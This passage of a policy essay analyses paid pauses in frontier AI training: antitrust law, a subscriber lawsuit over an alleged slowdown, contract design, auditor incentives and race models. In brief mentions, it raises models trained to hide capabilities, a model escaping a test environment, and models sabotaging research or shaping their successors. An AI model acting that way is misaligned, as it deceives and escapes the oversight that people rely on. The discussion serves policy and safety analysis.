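Smaller developers have the most to lose from a delay that the leaders welcome. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, money and customers. Perplexity, another AI company, urged scepticism whenever a business asks for regulation that protects its position. WKAR reported that Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warned that rivals shut out of a market may have to close or sell themselves to the leader. Unlike Bedoya, Frosst and Perplexity have a commercial interest in the question, as the leaders do.

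The strength of the objection depends on what the pause forbids. If everyone has to stop training, a company six months behind the leaders stays six months behind. If the government instead sets a ceiling at the leaders' present level, companies below it can keep training. David Bellamy's institute, for example, could reach the ceiling in about six months. The leaders would then still have more chips and customers, but not better models.

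A ceiling would be better for competition than a total freeze, but the government would have to pay leading developers more to accept it. They might accept a freeze for little or nothing because it preserves their lead, which a ceiling would shrink as rivals caught up. A ceiling might also be worse for safety because, judging by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, equally capable developers could race harder once it was lifted.

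Supporters of a pause can also accept the objection and argue that avoiding a catastrophe matters more than how many companies compete. That argument is persuasive if the pause substantially lowers the danger, but it doesn't justify rules that exclude smaller companies without making anyone safer. For example, a small developer might struggle to afford a 30-day government review that a large one could easily afford, so officials could pay for the review or exempt models well below the frontier.

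### The lawsuit over pacing

Consumers have made a related complaint. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They trace the start of the coordination to July's open letter from AI employees, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They claim the agreement harms them because their subscriptions will improve more slowly than they would have under competition.

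The plaintiffs object to the companies privately agreeing to slow down, but accept that each may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

None of the four companies immediately commented on the suit. SpaceXAI later tried to separate its part of the case and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). As of November, there was no known ruling on whether the companies had broken the law, and no widely reported answer from them to the central charge.

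The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because US law lets rivals watch and even copy each other. A memory-chip case in the same federal district shows what kind of evidence can help. In November Judge Noël Wise let consumers who alleged simultaneous production cuts proceed with claims that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had restricted supply together. The companies said they had only watched each other like hawks, but she thought the allegations were closer to "hawks flying in formation", according to The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead*. An appeals court had rejected a similar case against the same companies in 2022.

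Public statements are the AI plaintiffs' most visible evidence, but Altman committed specifically to admitting outside evaluators, which doesn't restrict anyone's output. The training halts of 2026 began at different times and followed different incidents, which looks more like separate decisions than a common plan. Private messages between the companies, if any exist, could show otherwise.

### Safety as a defence

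If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will probably argue that it made AI safer. US courts automatically condemn some agreements between rivals, such as plain deals to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

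Safety is hard to argue under that test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the antitrust law, since so many products can cause harm. AI developers who argued that competition was making their products dangerous would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

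AI developers would have a better defence for narrower cooperation. If they agreed on a common test for hacking ability, customers could compare models more easily and developers could still compete to build the best one. Sharing warnings about security flaws is similarly easy to defend. An agreement not to train anything stronger for six months is much harder to defend, because it stops developers from competing on the quality of their next models.

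Courts may also suspect that safety is a pretext. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private standards group to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code. The Supreme Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability. The US government has also treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust violation. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Those controls would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something they consider dangerous. A court that followed the engineers' case might give that difference little weight.

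### What a government order or contract would change

A pause carries much less antitrust risk if the government requires it, because a company that stops training to comply with a statute has not made an agreement with its rivals. Companies can also lobby together for such a law, since antitrust law generally doesn't punish sincere requests to the government, even self-interested ones.

Informal encouragement from officials would give AI developers little protection from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up prices argued that the government had known about and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised. A promise by the Justice Department not to sue would also give little protection, because private customers could still sue for three times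 their losses.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for government mediation, or at least a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Altman replied that developers need not wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called their bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

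David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, had already dismissed the idea on 13 September. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He gave developers no reason to expect an antitrust waiver, though he did not explicitly rule one out. He thought they already had good commercial reasons for restraint, including the risk of lawsuits after a damaging cyberattack. He said that agreeing to slow down only in exchange for their preferred regulation would look like blackmail, and he would presumably think the same of a request for money.

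Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". If they did, they would risk the kind of lawsuit that the subscribers filed five days later. Either company can legally stop on its own, but it would take on legal risk by making that decision depend on a promise from the other.

A paid contract could supply that condition. The government would sign separately with each developer, and every contract would say that the pause begins only when all the named companies have signed. Officials would carry any messages between them. If developers compared their asking prices or agreed on which terms to refuse, they could be guilty of bid rigging, which is a crime. Congress should still authorise the scheme explicitly, because a court might otherwise decide that the companies had used the government to reach a deal with each other.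 An American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere.

One existing law, the Defense Production Act, comes fairly close. It lets companies make voluntary agreements under government supervision and use them as a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Federal officials used the law in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. But it exists mainly to increase the supply of things the country needs, so it is uncertain whether it would cover an agreement to produce less.

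A court could also order a halt without payment. In November 2026, non-profits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers under California law to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending. Either order would let a company stop without an agreement with its rivals. If developers thought such an order likely, they would accept less for a voluntary pause, just as German coal owners bid lower under the threat of unpaid closure.

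## Paying for safety instead of delay

A contract or a court order can stop training for six months without requiring anyone to work on safety during that time. Officials can easily check how long a pause lasted, but they would struggle to measure what researchers learned during it. A fee based only on the length of the pause gives a developer no reason to do safety research.

### Paying for what is easy to count

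Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A strong reward for measured work can draw effort away from unmeasured work, so the employer may do better with a weak reward or a flat salary.

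If an employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their formula for the best reward comes down to

$$\alpha = B_1 - k\,B_2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the reward for each unit of the measured task, $B_1$ is the value of that unit, and $B_2$ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task. The worker gives up $k$ units of the unmeasured task for each extra unit of the measured one.

Suppose a month without training is worth $6 billion to the public, and the work of one safety research team is worth $4 billion. Suppose also that the developer moves half a safety team to product work for every month it pauses, to make up for lost sales. The government should pay $6 billion − 0.5 × $4 billion = $4 billion a month. If a team's work were worth $12 billion, the best payment would be zero, because the lost safety work would cancel out the public benefit of each extra month.

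But a pause could help safety research by freeing staff and chips. If each month of the pause added a quarter of a team, $k$ would be −0.25 and the government should pay $7 billion, more than the month is worth by itself. Before offering a monthly fee, officials therefore need to know where a developer's staff and chips would go when training stopped.

Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain this: a builder chasing the bonus would neglect workmanship, which is harder to measure. If careless work would make the whole job worthless, and the builder will do some careful work without a bonus, a flat fee is best. A flat fee might similarly suit a developer that already values safety research, but one that doesn't would take the money without doing the research.

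A government can also restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task. For example, the contract could forbid the developer from moving safety researchers to product work. Or the government could split the work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend when some tasks are much easier to measure than others. It could pay the developer to stop training and pay independent researchers a salary to study safety. The developer's contract would have to guarantee those researchers access to its models.

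### What the payment could depend on

| Payment depends on | Who measures it | How a developer could game it | How closely it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months without training | Auditors who confirm that training has stopped | Prepare the next training run during the pause | Loosely |
| Compute withheld from training | Auditors with access to internal logs | Exaggerate its earlier plans, or label training as something else | Fairly well at first, less as training methods improve |
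| Spending or compute on safety research | Accountants and technical auditors | Relabel ordinary research as safety research | Only if the research is useful |
| Published results | Outside researchers | Publish many minor findings | Only if other developers use the results |
| Passed evaluations | Independent testers | Train the model for the test, or to hide what it can do | Well for dangers that the tests cover |
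| Assessed risk | A panel of outside assessors | Mislead or pressure the assessors | Best in principle, but nobody has shown that assessors can estimate it reliably |

Tying payment to safety evaluations looks attractive because the pause would last as long as the danger did. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm may pause until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. But if a government paid $2 billion a month until a developer's model passed a safety test, the developer would profit by failing. If the government instead paid $12 billion on the day the model passed, the developer would look for an easy test. A fixed fee, with a test that officials choose, would remove both incentives, but the developer would probably charge more because it could not be sure when it could resume.

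The most direct test of safety would be whether a catastrophe happens. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) mention a deposit that an AI company would pay in advance and get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. They compare it to bottle deposits. In Michigan, people returned 95 percent of bottles after the first year of its deposit scheme. An AI deposit could work for frequent, modest harms.

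Paying developers a bonus for avoiding a catastrophe would fail if the catastrophe were rare, because careless developers would nearly always collect the bonus too. Suppose careful work would cut a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 percent a month to 0.5 percent. Over six months, a careful developer would avoid a catastrophe 97 percent of the time and a careless one 94 percent. If the careful work cost $1 billion, the bonus would have to be about $35 billion to make it worthwhile. If the monthly risk were 1 in 10,000 and careful work halved it, the bonus would have to be over $3 trillion.

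After a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to collect the money. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that regulating companies by judging them after the fact is useless when one failure is irreversible. Officials could pay developers for avoiding smaller incidents, such as a model escaping a test environment, but developers would then have a reason to hide them. A contract should pay for prompt incident reports and penalize concealment.

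### The AI Futures Project's limits as contract terms

The AI Futures Project wrote its August 2026 proposals as rules, but a government could also pay developers to accept them. The split described above would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving developers at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

If the results are published, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research, which is difficult because most research improves both safety and capability. A company that used the published share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give its competitors the results. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real models.

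The group would therefore start with about 5 percent for published safety research, a share small enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. Auditors could let researchers withhold particular details. The government would raise the share towards 25 percent once the arrangement was producing useful safety work. In a contract, the fee could rise with the share.

A fixed percentage restrains a company less as it grows. A developer with a million chips would have 50,000 left for capabilities. If its fleet doubled every six months, it would have 200,000 a year later without breaking the contract. The government should therefore also cap the number of chips. The group also admits that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is less useful.

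The group's alternative is a minimum age for models used in AI research. Developers could train new models, but couldn't use them to help with AI research until nine months after training ended. A new model would have less opportunity to sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably use it before the company's own researchers did.

The more AI was speeding up research, the more the age limit would slow progress. This could help a government negotiate a fee, because a developer that claimed AI contributed little to its research could hardly demand billions to use an older model. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work would be sensible, though developers could hide other work in them.

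The group's preferred long-term rule is a ceiling on risk. Several outside organisations would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. The group's example limit is about 1 percent a month for each company. Three companies at that limit would together reach a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The group acknowledges that this is enormous compared with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It chose the figure to show what the US might achieve while staying ahead of China, starting from a 75 percent risk at full speed.

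A risk ceiling would let developers reduce danger in ways other than slowing down. They could use less efficient models whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a model that had tried to influence the training of its successor. But the group expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and worries that a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The ceiling also rewards low risk now without ensuring that anyone does the research needed for later systems.

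Payment would increase the pressure on assessors. If a developer received $5 billion for keeping its estimated risk below 1 percent, the difference between estimates of 0.9 and 1.1 percent would be worth $5 billion, although no assessor could reliably tell the two apart. Shares of compute are easier to check and harder to manipulate, so they are a better basis for payment. Risk assessments would be more useful for deciding when a pause should start or end.

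### Whether a pause would make incentives worse

Some critics think any pause would encourage more dangerous behaviour than it prevented. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a supporter of pausing reports a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs, who argues that the reward for breaking a pause would be enormous. AI is also unusually useful in secret, because the owner of a model can put it to work without revealing it, while a country usually has to reveal a secret weapon to gain much from it.

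antra also thinks that few smaller companies now try to improve the most capable methods because investors expect the leaders to get there first. A pause would give them a reason to try, and the threat of regulation would scatter chips onto the black market. antra expects limits on training to break down within three or four years, and doubts that politicians would ever agree to lift a pause in an orderly way. The supporter came away more wary of pausing, but still wanted a slowdown that governments had planned carefully in advance.

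The conversation was informal and offers little evidence for these predictions. A paid contract would avoid one of the problems, because it would expire on a fixed date unless politicians voted for more money. The companies would lobby for that money if the pause had been profitable, so the contract should not promise renewal. Payment doesn't solve the problem of smaller companies, because paying the leaders gives the government no control over anyone who hasn't signed.

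### A possible contract

Suppose the government agrees to pay each leading developer $12 billion for a six-month joint pause. It deposits all the money with an independent trustee at the start, so a later Congress can't refuse to pay. The trustee releases the money in stages.

| Time | Payment to each developer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | Auditors have full access and confirm that training has stopped |
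| Month 3 | $2 billion | No breach, and the developer has provided the promised compute for safety research |
| Month 6 | $3 billion | The same, and auditors have approved a plan for restarting |
| Month 12 | $3 billion | The developer has restarted in the agreed stages |
| Month 24 | $3 billion | Auditors have found no breach in the stored records |

The contract would require a minimum amount of safety research but pay no bonus for extra papers, because a bonus would encourage quantity. Small breaches would cost a fixed sum per chip, like the Multilateral Fund's deductions for each tonne of gas.

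For serious breaches, the contract needs a clawback, a clause that makes the developer return money it has already received. By the end of month 6, each developer has received $6 billion and has $6 billion still to come. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the threat of losing the remaining money deters a developer only if it would gain less than $3 billion by cheating. If it would also have to return the first $6 billion, the limit rises to $6 billion and stays there until the last payment.

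A clawback works only if the company can repay the money, so a start-up might have to provide a bank guarantee. Even then, having to repay $6 billion won't deter a developer that expects to gain far more by cheating, so the contract may also need penalties larger than the fee.

The auditors need good incentives too. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private regulators who choose whether to invest in good detection methods. AI companies see how careful a regulator is before they decide whether to follow the rules. If the government pays regulators only for the violations they catch, a careful regulator that deters every violation earns nothing, so it stops investing and the companies go back to ignoring the rules.

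Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless the government discovers that they missed a violation. Suppose a careful audit costs $10 million, a careless one costs nothing, and the fee is $15 million. A careful auditor makes $5 million. If developers cheat whenever an audit is careless, a careless auditor makes less than that only if the government discovers more than two-thirds of the violations the auditor misses. With a $30 million fee, discovering more than one-third is enough. Paying auditors well is cheap compared with a $12 billion contract, but the government still needs its own staff to recheck some of their work. The trustee should pay the auditors so that they don't depend on the developer for future business.

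### Rewards and penalties in an AI race

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) compare rewards and penalties in a simple model of an AI race. Pairs of developers compete for a large prize. A cautious developer pays for safety measures and moves at speed 1, while a reckless one skips them and moves at a higher speed $s$. If a reckless developer wins, it loses everything with probability $p_r$. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour has earned more.

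If reckless developers move 1.5 times as fast as cautious ones, caution spreads without help when the risk is above 78 percent. Below 33 percent, the extra speed is worth the risk even for developers as a group. In between, the group would do better if everyone were cautious, but recklessness spreads.

The developers in the model can influence one another. A cautious one can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or help another cautious developer by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action slows the developer that takes it. If punishing slows both sides by $\delta$, where $\delta$ is less than $s$, and the race is long, developers who punish have the advantage over reckless ones when

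$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s - 2\delta}$$

If rewarding adds $b$ to the recipient's speed and takes $a$ from the giver's, developers who reward have the advantage when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1 + b - a}{3s}$$

With $s = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$, punishment lowers the threshold from 78 to 60 percent, even though the punisher loses as much speed as its target. Rewards lower the threshold only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. A net gain of 0.5 lowers it to 67 percent.

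When the risk is below 33 percent, strong penalties that put little burden on those imposing them discourage speed that would have benefited the group, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that penalties may work better when the risk is clearly high.

This somewhat supports paying developers while the danger is uncertain, but the rewards in the model work by making cautious developers faster. A government paying for a pause wants developers to slow down, and a developer could spend its fee on chips for the next training run. The model and the related game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also assume that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster could kill people everywhere, the danger of moving fast would outweigh the benefits to society at risks far below 33 percent, which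 weakens the objection to strong penalties.

A later version of the model is closer to a voluntary contract. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), developers choose whether to promise caution. The promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and only those who break it face punishment. When risk is in the middle range, this produces more caution than punishment alone, and it does not discourage useful speed when risk is low.

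A paid pause could work the same way, with a clawback for developers that sign and then cheat, and no penalty for those that never sign. Leaving developers free not to sign is harder to defend if one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone. Punishment also has to be strong enough to deter cheating. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), a model of repeated dealings between users and developers, unsafe behaviour can persist or even dominate when enforcement is weak.

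### Taxes, liability, permits and prizes

A tax can give a developer the same reason to cut training as a payment does. In the earlier example, a developer earned $600 million by cutting its training from 120,000 chips to 60,000. With a tax of $10,000 on each training chip, the same cut would save the developer $600 million. The tax needs no baseline, so the developer gains nothing by exaggerating its plans, and the public receives $600 million from the remaining 60,000 chips instead of paying that amount.

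Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposed "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell to users. It would make serving customers less profitable while leaving training untaxed, so it could push developers towards training. A tax on training compute would slow development better, but it needs a new law, and a developer that expected a big enough reward might pay the tax and carry on.

Liability and fines also avoid spending public money on developers. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use AI bear some of the cost when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer model. The paper finds that audits and fines can raise investment in safety without extra public funds, but that they lower the profits from using AI, which may slow its adoption. These measures do little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

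Tradable permits would let the government cap total computing and leave companies to decide who uses it. Bornstein and Bedi propose them to save energy and help smaller developers compete. They explain that governments usually give permits away, either in proportion to a company's past use or according to an efficiency standard. Permits based on past use would encourage developers to inflate their baselines.

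Trading would also let one company collect enough permits for a very large training run. The most likely buyer is the company with the most valuable project, and as with the auctions, that project might also be the most dangerous. Rewarding efficiency could add to the danger by helping developers get more capable models from the chips they are allowed. A permit scheme meant to improve safety would therefore also need to limit the size of each training run.

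Prizes pay for results rather than restraint. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends them for problems with a clear goal but no obvious best team to fund. One candidate is using a data centre's power consumption and other signals to tell whether its chips are training a model or serving customers. The paper also proposes a contest in which teams would run real AI systems under mock agreements and win money for cheating without being caught, or for proving that another team had cheated. US agencies already have legal authority to run prize competitions, and philanthropists could fund them.

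Officials would struggle to design a prize for making advanced AI safe, because nobody can yet specify a test that would prove success. For safety research, the same recommendations include direct government contracts with AI companies to subsidise the compute their safety teams use. These contracts could begin without a pause, and the government could stop funding teams whose work outside experts found unhelpful.
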